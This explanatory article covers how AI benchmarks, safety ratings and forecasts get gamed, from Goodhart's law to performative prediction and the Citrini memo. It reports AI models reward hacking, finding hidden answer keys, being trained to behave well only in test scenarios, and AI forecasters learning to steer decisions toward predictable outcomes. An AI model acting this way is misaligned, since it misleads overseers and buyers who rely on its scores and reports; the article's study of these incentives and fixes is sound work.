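# How people game published AI forecasts, benchmarks and safety ratings, and how to make it pay less

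## What does it mean to game a published forecast or score?

People outside the AI labs get much of what they know about AI systems from published numbers, such as the probability that a model will pass some test by a certain date, the percentage of coding problems that a new model solves, or the rate at which it breaks the rules of a task. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how labs use such scores to promote new models and companies use them to decide which tools to buy. Anyone who stands to gain or lose money on a number has a reason to change it, and it is often easiest to do so without changing what the number is supposed to represent. Economists and social scientists have written about this problem since the 1970s, mostly in relation to central banks, schools and police departments.

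A forecast is a statement about the future, usually a probability or a date. "There is a 70% chance that some model will score above 90% on this test by June" is a forecast that can be checked in June. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examines benchmarks under four headings: the phenomenon (such as programming skill), the tasks that stand in for it, the metric that turns answers into a number, and the claims people base on that number. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by benchmark score or users' votes.

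A model runs a benchmark inside a harness, which is the software, prompts and tools it uses to read the tasks and act on them. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model, so *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists results on GameDevBench, a set of 333 tasks in the Godot game engine, for 21 pairings of model and harness.

A safety rating is a published grade for how often a model does something harmful or forbidden. The security company Gray Swan publishes one, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, with 17 criteria. Its rates for reward hacking (chasing a task's score without doing the task) were 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, covers similar conduct and puts Claude Opus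 5.5 at 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Any such rate depends on the scenarios chosen for the test.

### Improvement, adaptation and gaming

Suppose a tracker of this kind reports that a model cheats on half its tasks. The developer may retrain the model to cheat less everywhere, which is a real improvement. Gray Swan wants this outcome, and its co-founder Zico Kolter hopes to start a "race to the top", according to Heute's *Diese KI-Modelle tricksen am häufigsten*. A company that had planned to buy the model may instead keep it away from the payroll system. This is honest adaptation, because the company uses the number as information and has no interest in changing it. Or the developer may work out what the test scenarios look like and train the model to behave well only in those. This is gaming, which means acting to improve a published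 number, or to profit from it, without improving what the publisher set out to measure.

People can make a forecast or score wrong by responding to it honestly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on predictions that change the outcomes they predict. When a navigation app names the fastest route and enough drivers take it, the route jams, though nobody meant to fool the app. Loan applicants who rearrange their finances to get a better score from a bank's credit model are gaming it, because they do mean to fool it, and their case calls for a different response.

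The line between gaming and improvement is harder to draw. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) uses "benchmark gaming" for any strategic action meant to raise a model's leaderboard position, the most direct being training on the test data. Taken literally, that definition is too wide, because it includes building a better model in order to climb the leaderboard. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a subtler practice, in which developers pick training examples that closely resemble the test questions and get an effect similar to memorisation.

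Sometimes there may be no clear line between gaming and improvement. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) scores code-reviewing tools by whether human programmers act on their suggestions. A vendor could flood programmers with trivial fixes to spacing, which is plainly gaming (and lowers the tool's precision when they ignore the fixes). But the most sophisticated strategy would be to make suggestions that programmers do act on, and the paper concedes that nobody could tell this apart from legitimate improvement. A workable test is to give the model new questions on the same skill, written by someone else after training has ended, and count whatever part of the gain remains as improvement, though people still have to agree on what counts as the same skill.

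Someone who wants a number to come out differently can act at three points:

- The outcome. An employee who has bet that a model will ship before July can press for an earlier launch.
- The measurement. An AI agent that finds a hidden answer key, one of the shortcuts that IT Brew mentions, raises its score while its skill stays where it was.
- The readers' beliefs. A developer can print the 80% of its projects that compile beside the 50% of a rival's that pass a functional test. Both figures would be true, but as *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* points out, they are different quantities that happen to share a percentage sign.

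A secret test set can protect the measurement, but it does little against a misleading press release and nothing against an employee who has bet on the result.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart advised the Bank of England around 1970. The Bank had estimated how much money people in Britain would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates, found the relationship stable, and used it to argue for lifting direct controls on bank lending. Within a couple of years the relationship broke down. Banks began competing hard for deposits, and some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money just to deposit it. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that similar relationships broke down in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974. The worst breakdown was almost always in the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

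Goodhart turned the observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Australia. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the original wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, according to the essay *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*. The essay adds that Goodhart could hardly have opposed targets in general, since he advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting. His narrower point was that a correlation observed when nobody is using it for control is poor evidence of what will happen when somebody is.

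The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a related conclusion from social programmes. His law makes two claims about a number that people rely on for social decisions. The more they rely on it, the more reason others have to falsify it, and the more it tends to damage the activity it was supposed to track. His clearest case came from Texarkana, where private contractors were paid to teach schoolchildren according to the pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to questions on that test and argued that a higher score was the agreed goal. Most people found this scandalous, but they disagreed about whether contractors could drill pupils on similar questions from other tests. People now have much the same argument about training AI models on examples that resemble test questions.

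Campbell's second claim is the more worrying one for AI, because developers can train a model on the same measure used to grade it. The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that labs cause cheating, flattery and overconfidence by training models hard on measures such as user approval and task completion. The mechanism is plausible, but the piece doesn't measure how much of that behaviour comes from the metrics.

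Both laws predict that measures fail under pressure, but neither separates the ways they fail. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways, and in each, optimisation breaks the statistical link between a goal and the measure used as its proxy.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a score is true ability plus random error, picking the highest score also favors lucky errors. When fifty nearly equal models take a short test, part of the winner's lead is probably due to chance. If ability and error are independent, normally distributed and equally spread out, the winner's expected lead over the average on a second test is half its lead on the first. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

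Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a score into a range where it no longer tracks what it is meant to measure. A coding test may separate weak models from good ones but not help a buyer choose between models that all score above 95%, where the last points depend on a few faulty questions.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be long, but a system that selects for length gets longer answers that are no better.

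Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims, such as a developer who adds a benchmark's questions to the training data because customers use the score to decide what to buy.

Most gaming falls under the adversarial variant. The other three can open a gap between score and ability without anyone trying to deceive, so a gap alone doesn't prove misconduct. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for misconduct more directly by estimating models' capabilities twice, once from benchmarks on which a frontier lab had publicly reported a result and once from the rest. It found no statistically significant sign that developers optimised for the publicised benchmarks or reported results selectively. The test was crude, because a single public mention put a benchmark in the first group, and the lack of a significant effect doesn't rule out gaming. Still, the result is a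 reason not to assume gaming whenever a score looks too good.

### A minimal model of the choice

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a benchmark score as the model's true quality, plus a systematic bias, plus noise that grows as the benchmark loses validity. Gaming is one source of the bias. To see how much of it a developer would choose, leave out the noise and let

score = a + g,

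where a is real improvement and g is gaming, both in points. Each point earns the developer a reward R, in sales or investment or prestige. The costs are c_a·a²/2 for improvement and c_g·g²/2 for gaming, so each further point costs more than the one before. The developer then maximises

R(a + g) − c_a·a²/2 − c_g·g²/2.

The next point of improvement costs c_a·a. Further improvement is worthwhile until that cost equals R, which gives a = R/c_a. The same reasoning gives g = R/c_g for gaming.

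If R = 2, c_a = 4 and c_g = 1, gaming is easier than real improvement. Then a = 0.5 and g = 2, so the score rises by 2.5 points, 2 of which come from gaming. Doubling the stakes to R = 4 raises improvement to 1 and gaming to 4, for a total gain of 5 points. Gaming's share of the gain stays at 80%, because it depends only on c_a and c_g, but a reader who takes the score at face value now overestimates ability by 4 points instead of 2.

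Gaming can change the ranking because developers' costs differ. If their costs were all the same, the ranking would not change. A second developer might have c_a = 2 and c_g = 4, perhaps because it has better researchers and more scruples. At R = 2 it improves by 1 point and games by 0.5, for a score of 1.5. It has made twice as much real progress as the first developer but scores a full point lower.

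The model also assumes that gaming takes nothing away from real work. If both instead draw on the same engineers, which we can represent by adding a cost of a·g, the first developer's two conditions become 4a + g = 2 and a + g = 2, so a = 0 and g = 2. The score still rises by 2 points, all of it from gaming. This illustrates Campbell's second claim, because the same developer would have improved by half a point if gaming had been impossible.

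The simpler model also leaves out rivals. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English language models, treats contamination (benchmark material in the training data) as a game in which a developer gains only by contaminating more than the others do. The developer also bears direct costs and an expected penalty for detection. If all developers contaminate equally, none gains an advantage, but all still bear the costs. In the simpler model, audits and fines would raise c_g.

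The two-effort model omits two more effects of gaming, which bias it in opposite directions. The first is that gaming can later turn into skill. An AI model drilled on imitation test questions may learn something generally useful, so a measurement taken now would count as gaming what would count as ability next year. The second is that gaming can do harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it damages the goal. The paper proves that the difference depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur. In the two-effort model, gaming never pushes ability below its starting point, even with the shared engineers, so the model may understate the harm.

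### Who can move the numbers

Other groups besides developers have a stake in evaluation results. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, while adopters use them to judge whether it can automate particular tasks. Governments also run tests themselves. The US standards agency NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The table lists the typical aims of each group and the levers available to it, but is not evidence that any group has used them.

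| Actor | Wants | Lever | What it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | High scores, good safety ratings, permission to deploy | Training data, harness, release dates, choice of results to publish | All three |
| Investors | Rising value of what they own | Funding, public statements | Outcome, beliefs |
| Bettors | A payout | Trades that shift the market's odds; for insiders, the event itself | Beliefs, sometimes the outcome |
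| Regulators | Safe systems and numbers they can defend | Legal thresholds, blind tests, fines | Outcome, measurement |
| Employers | Cheaper work, a stronger hand in wage talks | Purchases, hiring plans | Outcome |
| Forecasters | Accuracy, attention, influence | Wording of the question, timing of publication | Beliefs, and through them the outcome |

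## Can a forecast stay accurate once people act on it?

A forecaster can change an outcome without meaning to. In the 1940s the sociologist Robert Merton described a financially sound bank whose customers hear a rumour that it is about to fail. They rush to withdraw their savings, and since no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once, it fails. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning a false belief that comes true because people act on it. A forecast can also be self-defeating. For example, when a navigation app predicts that a route will be the fastest, so many drivers can take it that it jams.

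Hospitals run into both problems. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe models that estimate a patient's chance of returning to hospital soon after discharge. A high estimate can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home, so the estimate looks wrong even though it was useful. Other models estimate the chance that a patient will die. If doctors respond to a high estimate by withdrawing life-saving treatment, the patient may die because of it, and the prediction will look correct. A good track record is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill when the people who read the forecasts control the outcome.

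### Why an accurate forecast usually exists

Two papers from 1954 showed that an accurate public forecast is usually possible even when people's reactions make the predicted outcome less likely. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote one, and Herbert Simon wrote the other, on whether pollsters can publish correct election forecasts when voters react to polls. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites both for the idea that a correct public forecast is a fixed point, a number that is still right after people have reacted to it. A later blog post, *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, argues that some forecasts of disaster can't be accurate, because a high forecast leads people to prevent the disaster and a low one lets them relax.

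Let p be the published probability of some event and r(p) its real probability once people have read the forecast. The forecast is accurate if r(p) = p. Because r(p) is a probability, it is at least p when p = 0 and at most p when p = 1. So if r is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, at least one value of p from 0 to 1 gives an accurate forecast.

Suppose that a town's hospital has an 80% chance of filling up this winter if the published forecast is zero, and that each extra 10 points in the forecast make people careful enough to lower the real chance by 5 points. Then

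r(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p.

A forecaster who ignores how people will react publishes 0.8, people take precautions, and the real probability falls to 0.4. If precautions lower the probability by half the published forecast, the accurate forecast p satisfies p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53. When people see that forecast, their precautions lower the real probability to about 0.53 as well.

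If the same thing happens every winter in many similar towns, the forecaster can find this number by trial and error, using each year's result as the next year's forecast. Publishing 0.8 gives 0.4, and the results in the following years are 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.525. The distance from 0.53 halves each time because the slope of r is −0.5. If r(p) were 1 − p, the forecasts would alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever, even though 0.5 would be accurate. Moving only halfway towards last year's result would reach 0.5 in one step. For an event that happens once, such as the release of a particular AI model, there are no earlier rounds to learn from, so the forecaster has to guess r in advance.

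There may also be several accurate forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a bank run. Their reaction function is

r(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. A newspaper that starts at 50% and keeps revising will drift down to 10%, while one that starts at 70% will drift up to 90%. Both end up with a correct forecast, but the bank's chances of survival are very different. Being accurate doesn't settle which forecast to publish, or whether to publish one at all.

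### When no accurate forecast exists

The 1954 argument fails if a small change in the forecast can make people's reaction jump. A commenter on the blog post gives the example of a friend determined to prove your prediction of his half-marathon time wrong. Boeken and colleagues give a more serious example, loosely based on the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers order social distancing if the published probability of many infections is above one half, and otherwise do nothing. In this simplified example, distancing always prevents a wave of infections that would otherwise always come. Any forecast above one half therefore makes the real probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1. No forecast is right, and the least wrong one, exactly one half, is off by 50 percentage points.

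Real governments may not switch so sharply. Suppose the chance of distancing rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the forecast goes from 0.45 to 0.55. Then r is continuous, and a forecast of 0.5 is accurate. But nobody could count on hitting it, because a one-point slip to 0.51 makes the real probability 0.4, an error of 11 points.

Sharp switches do occur where institutions use cutoffs. Some public schools give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a set level. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin that pupils' actual chances of graduating jump at that cutoff. Legal thresholds for AI systems could have a similar effect if a small difference in a published number decides whether a rule applies.

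*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity (2026)*, a philosophy paper, also concludes that self-defeating reactions make prediction impossible in at least some cases. But in those cases the forecaster has to give one number, whatever people decide to do about it.

### Forecasts that depend on the action

A conditional forecast gives a separate prediction for each action. In the distancing example, a forecaster can predict many infections without distancing and few with it. If policymakers read this and order distancing, few people fall ill and both predictions remain true. This works here because the published forecast affects infections only through the government's decision, so it has no further influence once that decision is fixed. Climate scientists do much the same when they predict temperatures separately for different levels of future emissions.

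The blog post recommends conditional forecasts for catastrophic risks, including those from advanced AI. Its author suspects that forecasters who disagree widely about AI risk are partly answering different questions, because some assume strict regulation and heavy spending on safety while others assume neither. This is plausible, but the post has no data on how much of the disagreement would disappear if they stated their assumptions.

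Boeken and colleagues work out when the method is guaranteed to succeed. If you know only which things can cause which, a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist only if the action blocks every route by which the forecast could affect the outcome or become statistically linked to it. This condition can fail in several ways.

Residents, like the government, may react to the forecast. If they stay at home after reading an alarming forecast, the number of infections "without a distancing order" depends on what the forecaster published. Bank lending has the same problem. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a bank could account for the effect of high interest rates on default by predicting default separately at each rate, but applicants could still rearrange their finances to suit the model.

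The listed actions may also be too broad. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who asks for a prediction about lunch at each nearby restaurant but doesn't specify the dish. A prediction that she won't enjoy the meal may lead her to order something cheap, so the forecast can still affect the outcome after she has picked the restaurant.

A hidden common cause is harder to spot. Suppose the government bases its distancing orders partly on confidential hospital data, which also help predict infections. A gloomy public forecast might lead it to order distancing when the data are milder than usual. The outbreaks with distancing would then be milder on average, so the forecast would have changed the infection rate observed with distancing even though it had no effect on the virus.

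If nobody takes an action, nobody can check a forecast of what it would have led to. A dishonest forecaster can exploit this, though it matters little if the forecaster is honest.

### Models that change their own data

A bank's credit model makes thousands of predictions, and borrowers respond to all of them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this situation its standard mathematical form. Write θ for the numbers that define a model, and D(θ) for the distribution of the data that people generate once the model is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on a data point z. There are then two ways to define a good model:

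- A model is stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that it brings about. Retraining it on those data gives the same model back.
- A model is optimal if it has the lowest average loss when each model is tested on the data that it would itself bring about.

Neither implies the other, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. If we put numbers into their example, the model might predict heads with probability 0.5 + θ, while the real probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable model has θ = 0.25. It predicts 75%, the coin comes up heads 75% of the time, and the average squared error is 0.1875. The optimal model has θ = 0.33. It predicts 83% when the real probability is only 77%, yet its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.1833, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

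Developers usually respond to changed data by retraining, much as the forecaster in the hospital example kept revising. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this settles down to a single stable model if three quantities are in the right proportion:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how strongly people react. If two models differ by a distance d, the data distributions that they bring about differ by at most εd. The paper measures the difference between distributions by how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other.
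- β, the smoothness, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the model or the data change.
- γ, the strong convexity, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A large γ means that the data pin down the best model firmly.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. The process therefore converges if εβ/γ < 1, or equivalently

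ε < γ/β.

For the hospital forecast with a squared-error loss, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the bound is 0.5, which matches the halving seen earlier. Perdomo and colleagues constructed examples in which retraining never settles if any one of the conditions fails. The distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Mε/γ, where M is the limit on how fast the loss changes with the data, so the two are close when people react weakly.

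*Performative Prediction (2023)*, a survey that shares the original paper's main title, covers later work extending these results to several models that retrain at once and to models trained on their own output. Retraining a model on its own output converges if generated text or images are a small enough share of the training data.

Farina and Perdomo drop the limit on how people react. In their method, the developer keeps a collection of models and picks one at random each time. The models come from any learning procedure with "no regret", which means that over time its average loss is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. They prove that picking randomly among these models is approximately stable, even if a small change in the model can abruptly change how people react. The developer therefore doesn't need a single stable model, which may not exist or may be impractically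 hard to compute.

Forecasts can meet this guarantee and still be of little use. In a case much like the distancing example, the procedure's forecasts settle near one half while the outcome keeps switching between 0 and 1. No fixed forecast would have done better on the resulting data, so the developer has no reason to retrain, but a policymaker who reads any one of those forecasts learns almost nothing about what will happen.

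### What happens when people shift as fast as the model

A forecaster who can't give an exact prediction may still be able to give a range. In machine learning, a prediction set is a list of possible answers that should contain the right one with, say, 90% probability. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask whether this probability can be guaranteed for a stable model once people have adjusted to it. Unlike ε, their sensitivity measure L limits how much the probability of any event can change when the model changes by one unit. At L = 1, people's behavior can change as fast as the model does.

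They prove that if L is 1 or more, no procedure with a limited amount of data can guarantee both 90% coverage and a useful answer in every such setting. Their proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, the real probability of an event is always one point above the forecast, up to a maximum of 99%. In the second, it is always one point below, down to a minimum of 1%. A forecaster who publishes 50% sees the event happen either 51% or 49% of the time, and needs thousands of observations to tell which. Yet repeatedly revising the forecast leads to 99% in the first world and 1% in the second. A prediction set that rules out either answer would fall far short of 90% coverage in one of the worlds, so the only safe set is "yes or no". For any limited amount of data, the one-point gap can be made small enough that the forecaster can't reliably tell the two worlds apart.

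When L is below 1, the guarantee is possible but takes roughly 1/(1 − L)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much at L = 0.5, 11 times at 0.7 and 100 times at 0.9. In the paper's lending example, L is the effect of a loan on the borrower's chance of repaying it, multiplied by how densely applicants cluster around the bank's cutoff. These are worst-case results, so a forecaster who knows something about how people react may do better. Still, they suggest that when people react strongly to a forecast, keeping it accurate can take far more data, and sometimes no amount is enough.

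### Why an accurate forecaster may prefer to mislead

So far the forecaster has been trying to be right, but forecasters usually work for a reward. The standard rewards don't reliably encourage honest forecasts when those forecasts affect outcomes. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which forecasters who can't affect the outcome do best by reporting what they believe. A common one, the Brier score, penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

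Suppose a well-known forecaster publishes the chance that a start-up will raise money this year, and investors partly follow the forecast, so that

r(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

The accurate forecast is 60%. If she publishes it, her expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she publishes 100% instead, the real probability rises to 80% and her expected penalty falls to 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.20, so she scores better by publishing a forecast she doesn't believe.

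The expected Brier penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the real probability r, plus r(1 − r), which measures how unpredictable the event is. The honest forecast has a penalty of 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, while the exaggerated one has a lower penalty of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, because making the event easier to predict reduces her penalty by more than being wrong adds to it. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happens, rules out a forecast of 100% because its penalty for false certainty has no limit. But she would still do best by publishing about 82%, which makes the real probability about 71%.

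Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this can happen under every strictly proper scoring rule, even when there is only one accurate forecast and people react mildly. Under fairly weak assumptions about how people react, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate, unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. For the Brier score with two outcomes, the error can't exceed the slope of the reaction times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the start-up example that limit is 25 percentage points, and the actual error is 20. In a simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, the average distance between the highest-scoring forecast and the real probabilities was 0.10. The problem therefore isn't confined to contrived cases, but the simulated reactions were artificial, so we can't infer from them how far real forecasters depart from accuracy.

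### Changing how forecasters are paid

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules under which the best-paid forecast is as close to the truth as one likes, provided that there is a known limit on how strongly people react. But the stakes become extremely uneven. An error near 67% might cost the forecaster millions of dollars while the same error near 50% costs a few cents, and they prove that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect. If there are several accurate forecasts, as in the bank-run example, the forecaster still has a reason to prefer one at the end of the range. No scoring rule can give the guarantee when there are three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the yes-or-no case and constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, though Oesterheld and colleagues note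 that it considers only particular kinds of reaction.

Another approach is to stop paying for predictability. Boeken and colleagues propose to estimate how unpredictable the event was and take that out of the penalty. In the start-up example this leaves a penalty of 0 for the honest forecast and 0.04 for the exaggerated one, so honesty wins. For a forecast p that applies to n similar cases, of which a share q turn out "yes", the estimated penalty is

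(p − q)² − q(1 − q)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance variation in q. The formula needs at least two cases, so it can't be used for questions about one-off events, including many that people ask about AI.

Developers can also change how an AI forecaster is trained. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest holding the outcome probabilities fixed while the model improves its prediction, then updating them and repeating. The model is never rewarded for moving the outcome, and its final prediction depends on its starting point. They also show that a prediction market gets close to an accurate forecast if each trader has little influence on the price. Neither method helps much with a famous human forecaster who knows that people are listening.

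Conditional forecasts don't remove the incentive either. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a decision-maker wants a project to succeed and can choose plan A, which succeeds half the time, or plan B, which succeeds a quarter of the time. An honest forecaster reports 50% and 25%, the decision-maker picks A, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for A, the decision-maker picks B, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19 because B's outcome is easier to predict. The lie goes undiscovered because nobody tries plan A.

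The decision-maker could pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out. The forecaster then wants the best plan chosen but has no particular reason to get the probabilities right. Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make the forecaster favor a worse plan. To set the bonus, the decision-maker must know roughly how much better one plan is than the other and express success as a number. Alternatively, the decision-maker could sometimes choose at random, so that every forecast has a chance of being tested. But few governments or companies would commit to occasionally taking an action that everyone expects to go badly.

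Hudson's joint scoring uses competition instead. Two or more forecasters each predict the result of every action, and each receives their own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero. If a forecaster steers the decision towards a predictable action, everybody's score rises by the same amount and the gain cancels out.

Suppose two forecasters assess the same two plans, and the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each. If one forecaster reports 20% for plan A and the other honestly reports 50%, the decision-maker chooses A. The liar's expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34, against 0.25 for the honest forecaster, so the liar loses 0.09 and the honest forecaster gains it. If both report 20%, the decision-maker chooses B and both receive zero. Either could then gain 0.09 by reporting 50% for A, so the shared lie doesn't last.

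Hudson proves that in any equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only their own report, the decision-maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Among rules that don't depend on which outcomes the decision-maker prefers, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The decision-maker can handle a long list of actions by repeatedly comparing one half with the other and keeping the better half, so a thousand actions take about ten comparisons.

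Hudson also tested the idea on small AI models in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained on an ordinary score learned to steer decisions towards predictable actions. They became very accurate about the action the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving. Joint scoring also stopped the steering in models that had already learned it.

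The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters don't. In the experiments, models that made somewhat different predictions still behaved well, but that is limited evidence from an artificial setting. Forecasts for actions the decision-maker rejects can also remain inaccurate, unless they are so wrong that a rival could improve its score by getting one of those actions chosen. If the decision-maker occasionally chooses other acceptable actions, forecasters have a reason to be honest about those too, but not about actions the decision-maker would never take. Hudson's model also assumes that forecasters care only about their scores, whereas someone who owns shares in the start-up might accept a worse score to publish a forecast that attracts investors.

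## Who profits from a published AI forecast, and how?

To show that someone profited by publishing a forecast, you need a record of what they owned or earned, and evidence that the publication made it worth more. Investigators sometimes get that record, as they did with Andrew Left, an American short seller (an investor who makes money when a share price falls) who published reports on companies whose shares he traded. Prosecutors argued that his private trades contradicted what he told investors, and in June 2026 a federal jury convicted him of securities fraud, according to Law Street Media's *After Andrew Left, Short Sellers Face a New Question*. The evidence is seldom as clear for people who publish AI forecasts. Some have made money, some could have, and some have influenced others with no visible benefit to themselves.

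### The Citrini memo

On Sunday, 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small New York firm that sells investment research, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* as a free post on its Substack newsletter. The post is written as a memo from June 2028. In its scenario, US unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. Companies have replaced many of their office workers with AI. Those workers spend less, which reduces profits, so companies cut costs by buying more AI and laying off more people.

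The memo's other argument, as summarised in eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*, is that AI agents threaten companies that make money because customers would rather accept a bad price than spend time finding a better one. An agent would do the searching for them. If it booked a flight, for instance, it would probably pay the airline directly and avoid the credit card fee. In the memo's scenario, well-paid employees of such companies lose their jobs and stop repaying their mortgages, and a financial crisis follows.

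The preface calls all this "a scenario, not a prediction", a label that OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reprinted in full. Others left it out. Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) had a headline saying the S&P 500 was "to drop 38%". The economist Paul Krugman was reminded of Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. His *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* points out that thousands of listeners panicked even though the programme occasionally told them it was a drama.

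The label also makes the memo almost impossible to score. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, said only that he and his co-author, the AI entrepreneur and investor Alap Shah, weren't comfortable putting its probability at 0%, and no event in 2028 could refute that. Traders have since turned the scenario into a betting contract that pays if at least three of five economic conditions are met before July 2028, according to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*.

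The S&P 500 quickly went from a gain to a loss after the market opened on Monday and ended the day down more than 1%. Financial shares had their worst day since April. ServiceNow, DoorDash and American Express, all named in the memo, fell too. Financial Express' *Who is Alap Shah?* reports that a large software fund lost 4.8% and that IBM had its worst drop in 25 years. The shares and indexes that had fallen most recovered on Tuesday along with the rest of the market.

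The memo was one of several possible causes of that Monday's selloff. NDTV Profit's *Citrini Founder Shocked His AI Prediction Spurred Stocks Selloff* also mentions worries about tariffs, geopolitics and a new tool from Anthropic. Investors had already been selling software, insurance-broking and cybersecurity shares for weeks out of fear of AI, and the software fund's total fall since September was roughly 35%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction", and the evidence supports no more than "partly". The falls in the named companies are the best sign that the memo had an effect, but Citrini had chosen companies that looked vulnerable to AI, so they might have fallen anyway. Nobody can say how much of the 1% was due to Citrini without comparing the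 named companies with similar ones that the memo didn't name.

Rebuttals came within days. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a report by its strategist Frank Flight that used current economic data to argue against the scenario (Fortune, 2026). eFinancialCareers pointed to JPMorgan, which was struggling to make its programmers more than 10% more productive with AI. The bank's AI savings of about $150 million a year were roughly 0.14% of its costs, which ran to $2 billion a week. These are good reasons to doubt that the crisis will arrive by 2028, but they don't show whether anyone made money from the memo.

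### What its authors stood to gain

Citrini held no short positions in the companies it named, according to NDTV Profit. Its model portfolio included Nvidia, Alphabet and two Asian chip companies, and van Geelen said the firm was "definitely not allocated for a financial crisis". It manages no outside money. A prospectus lists the firm, under its legal name, as a possible seller of 50,000 shares in a fund that invests in robotics. If these were Citrini's main holdings, a fall in technology shares would have cost it money. Van Geelen had been giving the same warning since at least April 2025, when he told a podcast that a "sword of Damocles" hung over white-collar workers (Fortune, 2026). That makes it less likely that he invented the argument for a trade in February.

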